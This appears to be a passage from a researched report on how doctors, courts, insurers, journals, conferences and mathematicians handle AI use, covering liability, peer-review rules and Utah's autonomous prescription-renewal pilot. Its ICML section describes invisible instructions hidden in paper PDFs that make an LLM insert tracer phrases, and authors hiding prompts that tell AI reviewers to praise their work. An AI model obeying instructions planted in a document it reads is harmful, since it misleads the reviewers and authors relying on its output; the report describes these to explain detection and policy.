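Colleagues can also punish one another informally, by trusting someone less or sending them fewer referrals. The 2025 experiment *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* randomly assigned 276 practising clinicians to read about a physician who used no generative AI, one who used it as the main tool for making decisions, or one who used it to verify decisions. They then rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7.

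Clinicians gave the physician without AI an average rating of 5.93 and the one who relied on AI 3.79. The physician who used AI only to verify received 4.99, which closed a little over half of that gap. Ratings of competence and of the overall healthcare experience showed a similar pattern. The clinicians seem to have thought less of a colleague for using a tool that they themselves considered useful. They gave AI a mildly positive rating of 4.30 for improving accuracy, and rated systems customised by an institution at 4.96.

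*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller penalty among software engineers. The researchers asked 1,026 engineers at a technology company to assess the same piece of code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was 13% for female authors and 6% for male authors. Since only the stated sex of the fictitious author differed, part of this penalty looks like ordinary prejudice.

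These raters did punish delegation itself, since they marked the AI user down without learning of any mistake. That may be reasonable if weaker practitioners rely on AI more, but neither experiment tested whether they do. Both measured opinions of an imaginary colleague, and a real colleague's record over several years might outweigh the fact that they used AI.

The penalty gives doctors a reason to hide their use of AI, which conflicts with FSMB's advice to tell patients about it. Patients may also penalize doctors for using AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, participants were less willing to book an appointment with a physician who used AI for treatment decisions (3.15) than with one whose description did not mention AI (3.61). Using AI for administrative work also lowered the score, to 3.32. A doctor who discloses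 AI use could therefore lose patients to one who uses the same software without telling them.

### From punishing use to punishing refusal

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Other doctors usually testify about what a competent colleague would have done. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises a 2019 article in which Nicholson Price and colleagues worked through eight scenarios. The scenarios varied by whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its recommendation was right, and whether the doctor followed it.

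Suppose a program recommends three times the usual dose of a drug. A doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient has departed from the standard of care and may be liable. A doctor who gives the usual dose is generally not liable, even if the higher dose would have saved the patient. Under this approach, the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, and gives them little protection for following it when its advice is better than standard care.

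This could reverse as AI becomes normal. Suppose most hospitals run software that looks for strokes on brain scans, and a hospital without it misses a stroke. An expert witness for the patient can testify that a competent hospital would have used the software. Not using AI becomes the breach, and the doctor has to explain why human judgment alone was good enough.

Traditionally, this change would come only after most doctors had adopted the tool, because courts mostly let the profession's customs set the standard of care. One exception was *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington state's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple glaucoma test, although their colleagues did not routinely test people under 40. Few other courts followed. But in 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges,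 moved away from custom. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) describes the institute's revised standard as a more patient-centred concept of reasonable care. If courts adopt it, good evidence for an AI tool might make refusing to use it negligent before most doctors have adopted it. The profession would then lose some of its power to decide when AI becomes compulsory.

Jurors may already be moving in this direction. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Physicians Practice (2026) that AI "could eventually redefine the standard of care". She pointed to an earlier experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice. Participants judged doctors more favorably for accepting advice to give standard care. Rejecting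 advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection, although the older legal analysis implies that it should.

### The radiologist who overruled the machine

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had roughly 1,300 American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants said whether they sided with the patient or the radiologist.

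In the brain-bleed case, 50.0% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 72.9% when the AI had detected it. In the cancer case, the shares were 63.5% and 78.7%. The radiologist made the same error each time, but it looked much less excusable when the AI had correctly flagged the problem.

The researchers also told some participants how often the AI raised false alarms. This lowered support for the patient from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain-bleed case but had much less effect in the cancer case. A hospital that records its software's error rates could therefore help radiologists defend a decision to overrule the software.

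Unlike a real jury, the participants read a short text, heard no opposing experts and did not have to persuade one another. They also knew that the patient had the disease. A radiologist sees a flag before anyone knows whether it is right, and following a false one can lead to needless scans or surgery. The experiment included only missed diagnoses, so it cannot show how jurors would treat that harm.

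Even so, a radiologist who reads these results has a reason to agree with the machine. Radiologists gain nothing legally by correctly overruling it, but if they are wrong, the patient's lawyer can use the record of that decision. Malpractice law, which is meant to make doctors careful, could therefore turn an independent check into a formality. FSMB's rule that doctors must be ready to defend a departure from AI advice also encourages agreement.

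### Doctors ask to share the blame

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, wants others to bear more of this risk. When FSMB published its guidance in 2024, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, objected that it made the physician solely liable for harm from AI. He told Law360 that the AMA believed in "shared liability". Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised at the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should carry some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

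On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a fuller framework that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not be expected to stand between the AI and harm to patients, because much of the development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the association also holds that human oversight cannot make up for poor design or missing evidence. This position is notable because the profession's authority rests partly on the value of its oversight.

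*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, in which a customer promises to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Contract terms that keep a human in charge of decisions can have a similar effect, protecting the company as well as the patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

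In November 2026 the AMA asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose the limits and performance of their products. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular tool, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for the harm.

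The last demand is the easiest to defend, because a doctor who cannot refuse a tool has little control over the risk. The general shield is harder to reconcile with the profession's case for human judgment. If doctors must make the final decision because somebody has to answer for it, they cannot also expect to be excused whenever the software misleads them. The shield's effect depends heavily on how a statute would define use "as intended". If the definition required doctors to check the recommendation against the patient's symptoms and records, the shield could reward good review, but if they only had to follow the instructions on the screen, it would reward them for agreeing with the software.

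Shifting liability to companies could also leave patients worse off unless they can win their claims. Cohen told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to learn how a system works, propose a safer design or prove that the AI caused the harm. The doctor, hospital and developer may also blame one another. ACSH, an American science-advocacy group, summarises a review of software lawsuits that included 51 cases with a human in the loop. Where doctors oversee a tool, patients must show that it was unreasonable to follow or reject its output. According to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, few courts have yet ruled on how to divide blame for injuries from medical AI.

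### What insurers exclude and require

Insurers can restrict AI without waiting for courts. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including some that cover professional errors. A firm with such a policy could have to pay for an AI mistake itself, even if its staff had reviewed the output carefully.

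Such exclusions do not yet seem common in doctors' malpractice insurance, which is a separate product. Price and colleagues advised doctors to ask their insurers how their policies cover the use of AI. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, training material from a malpractice-insurance programme, concentrates on contracts with vendors. It recommends negotiating for indemnification, adequate insurance on the developer's side and terms that stop the developer from relying on its disclaimers. A large hospital may be able to get these terms, but a doctor with a small practice probably has to accept the standard contract.

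Lawyers' malpractice policies typically cover a client's losses but exclude fines and court sanctions, so the lawyer who signed the brief, or the firm, has to pay them. This keeps the penalty personal, as it must be to deter.

### Delegation without a visible error

ABA Formal Opinion 512 forbids leaving a lawyer's judgment to a tool, but courts have mostly punished false citations. A lawyer could have AI write a brief, check that the citations are real, and sign it without testing the argument against the evidence. This would save several hours, and if the brief were sound, the judge could not tell that the lawyer had skipped that work. As AI gets better at citing real cases, sanctions for false citations could become rarer even while lawyers delegate more of their thinking.

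Punishing someone just for delegating a judgment to AI requires a rule against it and a way to detect it. The machine-learning conference ICML had both in 2026, when it rejected papers by researchers who had used AI for peer reviews after agreeing not to. Courts and medical boards rarely have either, because they permit AI and see only the finished work.

Records could help, and North Carolina's engineering board has told engineers to document their validation of AI output. In hospitals, Yesil reports, AI tools often reach patient records through shared accounts, which hide who used the tool. Individual logs could reveal a doctor who approves AI-drafted notes faster than anyone could read them. A medical board could act on that pattern before a patient was injured, which a malpractice court could not do.

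## Authorship, peer review and credit in research

Editors, conference organisers and funders can refuse a paper, a peer review or a grant application, though they cannot take away a researcher's licence. Since 2023 they have attached conditions about AI to all three, and some have started to punish people who break them.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says journals should not list a chatbot as an author, because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The human authors are responsible for everything they submit. They must state in the cover letter and in the paper how they used AI, and hiding it can count as misconduct.

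The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, took the same position in February 2023. It adds that software is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The American Mathematical Society's publications committee has adopted COPE's statement, and the society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces it.

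Medical boards reason similarly when they hold the doctor responsible for what the software recommends. The argument is weaker for authorship. *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, accepts that AI cannot answer for a paper but denies that an author has to. Existing practice partly supports this view. Journals list authors who died before publication, and papers in particle physics can have thousands of authors, few of whom could defend every part. In such cases a living co-author can still answer for the work. Accountability therefore seems to require only that every paper have at least one human author. Requiring all authors to be human also protects human credit, a reason editors mention less often.

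Few authors report using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to the JAMA Network and BMJ groups of medical journals disclosed it. At the JAMA Network journals, 68% of those disclosures concerned correcting or refining language. More authors probably use AI than disclose it, since they gain little by disclosing it and may lose the referees' respect, as doctors lost their colleagues' respect in the experiment on clinicians.

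### What funders forbid

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, bars AI from grant review. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) announced the ban in June. The Australian Research Council followed on 7 July, after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written. According to Library Learning Space, funders worried most about confidentiality, because an online tool might store an unpublished research plan and use it for training.

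Confidentiality is a weak basis for keeping people in charge, because a funder could run a model on its own computers and keep the research plan private even if the model wrote the entire critique. The journal editors' rule, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, has the same weakness. It lets referees use AI if the journal permits it, the manuscript stays confidential, and they disclose the use and check the output.

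NIH later set limits for applicants too. Under *Apply Responsibly* (2025), NIH does not treat an application that AI substantially developed as the applicant's original work, though applicants may use AI for limited tasks that reduce paperwork. The policy also limits how many applications one lead researcher may submit. This second limit is much easier to enforce, because NIH can count applications without knowing who or what wrote them.

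### ICML's two policies

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which need several reviews for each of many thousands of papers within a few months. Authors do most of this reviewing, unpaid. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer" for each submission. If that person reviews badly, the organisers can reject the submission without judging its merits, which is called a desk rejection.

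*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two anonymous surveys of past reviewers in November 2025. The first asked 1,100 people to choose between narrow and broad use of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), and 150 replied. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option, so the organisers included one in a second survey of 500 other reviewers, of whom 74 replied. About 40% of these respondents strongly preferred the ban when reviewing, and about 30% strongly preferred to use AI. About half said that, as authors, they would require the reviewers of their own papers to work without AI.

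With 74 replies, the sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The data support the organisers' conclusion that opinion was divided. About 70% of respondents said they would probably use AI to polish text they had written. About 40% said that a ban on such help would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

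ICML adopted two policies on the use of LLMs in peer review. Policy A bans them at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B lets reviewers give the paper to an LLM that will not train on it. They may use the LLM to understand difficult concepts, find related work and polish the finished review, but they may not ask it for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors or a draft of the review. ICML suggests that reviewers write their own summary and verdict outside the AI tool before asking it to improve the wording.

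Policy B is stricter than the American Bar Association's advice, which lets a lawyer use AI to draft a legal argument if a lawyer then judges it. ICML wants reviewers to form an opinion before they see one from the AI. A reviewer who starts from an AI's list of weaknesses may check every item and never look for a weakness that the AI missed. In this respect, Policy B is closer to responsible charge in engineering.

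Authors could require Policy A for their paper only if they were willing to review under it themselves. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had asked for it or said they would accept either policy.

### The hidden watermark

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explains how ICML caught reviewers who broke their promise. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF they hid an instruction, invisible to a human reader, that told an LLM to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted the LLM's answer into the review form would submit both phrases without noticing.

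The dictionary contains about 14 billion possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular pair for a paper was below one in ten billion. The chance of a false accusation also depends on how often each phrase occurs naturally and how many reviews are checked, and ICML had tens of thousands. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at one in 10,000. They could calculate this because they drew the phrases at random, so a human reviewer who had not seen the hidden text could match the pair only by luck, whatever their writing style. Someone also read each flagged review in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was reporting it.

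The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 reviewers. They deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers that depended on them, about 2% of all submissions. The first version of the post tied those papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March 2026.

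Some of the rejected papers had co-authors who had broken no rule. Courts usually fine only the lawyers responsible for a false citation, but under ICML's penalty a doctoral student could lose a publication because a colleague broke a rule. The penalty does give co-authors a reason to watch one another.

The watermark mainly catches careless copying. The method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer could delete the hidden text or rewrite the AI's answer. Some models also ignored the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests. A match does not show how much thought the reviewer gave the paper, and the organisers said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

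The 1% figure also understates how often reviewers broke the promise. Its denominator includes Policy B reviews, whose writers never made that promise, so the rate among Policy A reviews must be higher, even before adding the violations the watermark missed.

Policy B is harder to enforce because text that AI has polished can look much like text that AI has written. The organisers acknowledged that allowing polishing ruled out some detection tools. They could still punish invented content or very poor reviews, but a Policy B reviewer who let AI form the whole opinion and submitted a competent review would probably have gone unpunished.

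Authors have used the same trick, hiding instructions in their papers that tell an AI reviewer to praise the work. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, list such "prompt injection" among the abuses for which ICML may reject all papers by any author involved.

Income is a poor explanation for why many of the surveyed reviewers wanted to ban AI from peer review. They aren't paid to review, a ban makes reviewing take longer, and they work in the field that builds these systems. But their preference isn't purely selfless, because as authors they have a personal interest in careful human readers.

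### Disclosure at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed reviewers to use AI in 2026. It requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of LLMs and holds them responsible for the output. Detection software may flag texts for closer checking, but the organisers act only if a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence of a problem, such as an invented reference or a false claim. They may then reject the paper or, if the problem is in a review, the reviewer's own submissions.

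This procedure protects people who naturally write like a chatbot. It also leaves the organisers little to act on when an AI-written review has no obvious errors, and courts have the same problem with legal briefs.

Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI-detection software, analysed all ICLR 2026 reviews and classed 21% as fully AI-generated. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports this estimate and gives examples. One reviewer complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the LLM had failed to read the figures. Another paper's authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews that Pangram's software classed as fully AI-generated.

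The estimate is uncertain. According to the same article, the software missed some reviews that AI had clearly written. Pangram found that AI-generated reviews gave higher scores, but earlier analyses found the opposite.

The 21% at ICLR and the 1% at ICML measure different behaviour. Pangram judged the style of every review at ICLR, which allowed AI with disclosure. ICML counted only people who had promised to avoid AI and then left both hidden phrases in their text. Much of the difference probably comes from ICML's narrower method, though some may be real if most people who make such a promise keep it.

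### Human writing at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of mainly reporting results. For 2026, the track's chairs required authors to write the final text substantially themselves. Authors could use AI in the underlying research, but in the paper itself they could use it only for copy-editing or similar small changes. The two main reasons NeurIPS gives are that AI-generated text can depart from what the authors meant, which unpaid reviewers then have to check, and that if the text is good, it is unclear who deserves the credit.

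The chairs used Pangram's software, which divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and reports the share that it flags as AI-generated. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the submissions. A long passage might contain only a little AI text, so the chairs repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Such estimates therefore depend heavily on passage length, although the shorter passages also made the software miss more AI-written text.

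The chairs also took passages from ten papers published in 2022, before ChatGPT, and had an LLM edit or rewrite them in different ways. The software flagged none of the permitted edits and did flag uses that clearly broke the rule. But with only ten passages, finding no false flags for any one kind of editing is compatible with a true error rate of about one in four. A larger check on 159 papers from 2022 found none with half or more of its passages flagged. Those papers also predate ChatGPT, so the check did not cover text edited with it.

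The chairs rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, normally without appeal. Of these, 22 had lower scores than the rest, but their authors had denied using AI or left the declaration blank. The chairs asked for proof that another 123 papers had followed the rule. Their authors had to supply a version history and show that the AI edits had added no new substance.

The policy allowed AI in the research behind a paper, but authors who appealed had to show that they had developed the paper's substantive content independently of AI. An honest author who had kept no early drafts could also fail. The chairs defended putting the burden on authors because they thought it wrong to place the burden of finer distinctions on the whole research community. They expect such audit trails to become standard, which would give conferences the kind of record that North Carolina's engineering board already asks engineers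 to keep.

### When conferences use AI themselves

Conferences have also tested AI as an official part of reviewing. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an AI system that checked human reviews (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The system processed more than 20,000 reviews and privately alerted reviewers to comments that were vague, mistaken about the paper or unprofessional. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and 27% of those who received it revised their reviews, adding an average of 80 words. Researchers who did not know which version they were reading found the revised reviews more informative.

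At its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave papers in the main track an additional, clearly labelled AI review without a score or a recommendation, and left the decision to people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and committee members who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on technical accuracy and research suggestions. Those who chose to respond may not represent everyone, and they may have preferred some reviews that were wrong. Still, it is hard to defend a ban on AI reviewing only on the grounds that people find more errors. The stronger reasons are that somebody should answer for a rejection and that researchers should decide which questions are important in their field.

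ICML planned a more limited use of AI for 2026. Authors would be able to get feedback on their drafts from an advanced LLM until a few days before the deadline, so they could correct mistakes before volunteer reviewers read them. The reviewers' role would stay the same.

### Mathematicians defend human credit

Because computers can check formal proofs, mathematicians' recent statements focus less on AI's mistakes than on credit, understanding and control over the direction of research.

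The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a September 2025 conference in the Netherlands. A working group published it in June 2026, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and about 4,400 people had signed it by late November. It asks mathematicians to disclose their tools, keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues, and take sole responsibility for the correctness of their results and citations. It says credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems" because AI may hide the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it.

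Human responsibility still has a practical purpose when a computer has checked a proof. The computer confirms that the steps prove the statement as someone encoded it. A person must make sure that the encoded statement means what the published theorem says, a difficulty that Alper and colleagues point out.

The declaration has 23 recommendations and no penalties. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls it an excellent starting point. Journals and funders could make some of the recommendations conditions of publication or funding, but mathematicians have no penalty like ICML's desk rejections that they could apply to a company that posts a proof on its own website.

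On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest prize, published a sharper statement, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI could solve major open problems but objected to AI companies using such problems as benchmarks. Their central claim, quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

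In a joint statement, 25 Fields medalists argue that famous problems have served as landmarks because people who solved one had usually found a new method, which others then simplified and taught until students could use it. If a machine produces the answer without this process, mathematicians may learn that a statement is true and little else. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 adds two complaints in its report on the statement, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Companies announce results too hastily to cite earlier work properly, which raises questions of plagiarism. Professors also give students problems partly to develop their abilities, and a quick answer from a machine can defeat that purpose.

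Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Simple hostility to the technology therefore does not easily explain his change of view. The winners wrote the statement in about a week, without the broad consultation behind the Leiden Declaration, but more than 7,000 people signed it within the next week.

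Other mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that standards of understanding have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, already fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians may likewise need to work together to interpret an AI proof. Nguyen works for a company competing to develop AI, but his historical point does not depend on that.

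In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits that he and his colleagues fear for their jobs, and says that many public statements confuse this fear with the purpose of mathematics. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand the subject, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. His distinction suggests judging such statements by whether their demands would help people understand mathematics. Demands for clear explanations, proper citations and time for students would help people understand AI's results, while a demand that AI leave famous problems alone would mainly preserve the opportunity to earn credit for solving them.

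### Who signs an AI proof

Disclosure of AI use has spread quickly in mathematics. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of preprints (papers posted online before journal review) that acknowledged AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Mathematicians were certainly using AI more, but some of the rise may come from greater openness, since the Leiden Declaration asked for disclosure in June.

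A bare acknowledgement of AI use does not show whether the AI corrected the grammar or found the proof. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require details of how authors used AI. In his own essay, he names the model he used, lists its tasks, including checking facts and helping with the bibliography, and states that he wrote all the text himself.

Quanta reports that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. Anthropic's byline is more open about what did the work, but it conflicts with the COPE rule. OpenAI's byline meets COPE's legal objection, since a company can hold copyright and declare a conflict of interest. But it names no person whose reputation would suffer if the paper ignored earlier work, or whom readers could ask to explain a step. Neither byline would comply with the Leiden Declaration.

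Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 under the name of one of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge announced in four pages on his personal website that he had proved it, working with Claude. The accompanying formal proof runs to 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. He can answer questions about the proof, but nobody could read that much code line by line, so his name does not assure readers that a person has followed every step.

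Mathematicians have had to do much of a referee's work after AI companies announced their results. In *No. 031*, Torres (2026) describes a public project in which volunteers revise OpenAI's October proofs, adding missing citations and clarifying obscure arguments. Anthropic and OpenAI also co-fund a $15 million Simons Foundation programme that gives mathematicians access to AI tools and supports workshops on standards for evaluating AI. The money may help mathematicians keep up with the new results, but the two companies are also helping to finance the standards that will apply to their own products.

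## Organised medicine and AI that diagnoses or prescribes alone

Journals and conferences can refuse work that breaks their rules on AI, but medical associations have no such direct power over autonomous AI. The states decide who may practise medicine, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. An association that objects to software acting alone therefore has to persuade the states or the FDA.

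Radiologists objected early to AI that works alone, because companies were already selling software that reads scans. In June 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the FDA after its public workshop on AI in imaging. They doubted that the agency could reasonably assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without stricter testing and closer monitoring after release, and they advised against using it yet. Better evidence could in principle have met this objection. The FDA had already authorised an autonomous system in 2018, but that system only checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, whereas a radiologist reading a chest scan may find anything from a broken rib to a tumour.

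### "Augmented intelligence"

The AMA's first AI policy, adopted in June 2018, called the technology "augmented intelligence". *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*, in Becker's Hospital Review, traces the name to a report to the association's trustees a month earlier. A later policy explains the idea behind it, that AI should enhance human intelligence and the patient-physician relationship, not replace them. A system that acts alone does not augment anybody, so the name favours human involvement before anyone has looked at the evidence.

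The AMA nevertheless expected autonomous AI. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints older AMA policies. One, from 2019, states that developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for its failures and carry suitable insurance. It also supports paying for clinical AI that meets conditions such as validation and high-quality evidence.

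Another of these policies says that, "with few exceptions", a qualified human should be able to step in and override the software when it contributes to a medical decision. The greater the possible harm, the earlier in the patient's care this person should exercise judgment. The AMA defines a qualified human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. This definition resembles the North Carolina engineering board's demand that engineers be able to reproduce AI output themselves. The AMA's definition leaves out nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although states let them prescribe.

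Until 2026, the AMA preferred assistive AI but allowed for exceptions, and it had said who should pay when autonomous AI failed. It hardened its position after a state let a company try autonomous prescribing.

### How the Utah pilot works

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the state's regulatory sandbox for AI. On 6 January 2026 the state entered a sandbox agreement with Doctronic.

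The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describes how a patient can renew a prescription through a chatbot. The patient confirms their identity on a website, and the chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history. The software then searches a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds one and detects no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor from Doctronic's telehealth service.

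The pilot began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances such as opioids. Patients must still see a physician regularly, in person or online, and they or their pharmacist can ask for a human review at any time.

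The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for software that renews prescriptions. In Phase One, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and reviewers score the risk of each case where the physician and the software disagreed. In Phase Two, the prescription goes out first and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In Phase Three, clinicians check only a random sample. The state calls Phase Three semi-autonomous, but the software is fully autonomous for any patient whose renewal falls outside the sample, because no qualified person judges that case.

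In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal, though Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. The best-known American example of autonomous prescribing was therefore assistive AI for at least its first six months, under an agreement that allowed the state to end the doctors' review later.

### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned about the pilot only after patients could use it. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, says he and his colleagues found out from the news. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members (eight physicians and three physician assistants) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot at once, pending further discussion.

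The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical decision. Somebody has to ask whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Without this review, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Smith later gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Weighing such a complication is what Abbott called inference.

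The state refused the next day. It said practising specialists had examined the pilot before launch and that their suggestions had led to many changes. It described the board as advisory and invited its members to look at the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and recommend specialists. In a footnote, it added that the members had sidestepped the intent of Utah's open-meetings law by writing outside a public meeting. Smith, speaking for himself, summed up the message to the board as "you don't have a say in it".

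The state's main reason for refusing was that a physician still reviewed every refill, which kept the pilot at the standard of care. That addresses concerns about Phase One but not Phase Three, because the later phases remove this review.

Utah's reply also shows a limit of the licensing system, which is that the state that requires a licence can also waive it. The company needed only the state's agreement, because Utah's licensing division makes the decisions and the medical board advises it. The practitioners on a medical board may look more powerful than that because colleagues fear them.

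The programme dropped several drugs from the list in response to safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats, but blood thinners were still on it in July. It is unclear whether the board's letter influenced the removals. The department also promised to involve the board more in vetting future pilots.

### What agreement with doctors can prove

On 25 June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, wrote to the Utah board. It accepted that AI may help with routine work, but urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence. It noted that physicians in the pilot had rejected some renewals the software had approved, or had asked for more information, and argued that high agreement between software and doctors does not establish that the software is safe on its own.

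A program can agree with doctors on most prescription renewals and still miss every dangerous one. If doctors would refuse 3 renewals in every 100, a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time. A useful evaluation would report separately how many dangerous renewals the software caught and how many patients it wrongly refused.

Sample size is another difficulty. According to Stanford Law School's summary, physicians would review the software's output for the first 250 patients. If they found no dangerous approvals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. If those patients were spread over all 192 drugs, physicians would review only one patient, or none, for many of the drugs. Random sampling in Phase Three would find rare errors slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous and clinicians checked 5% of renewals, they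 would see, on average, one dangerous renewal for every 20,000 the software issued.

Agreement between physicians and the software may also overstate the software's accuracy. The American College of Physicians warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. A physician who sees that the software has approved a renewal may approve it too, and their agreement would then be counted in the pilot as evidence for the software. Reviewers could avoid this by deciding each case before seeing the software's answer.

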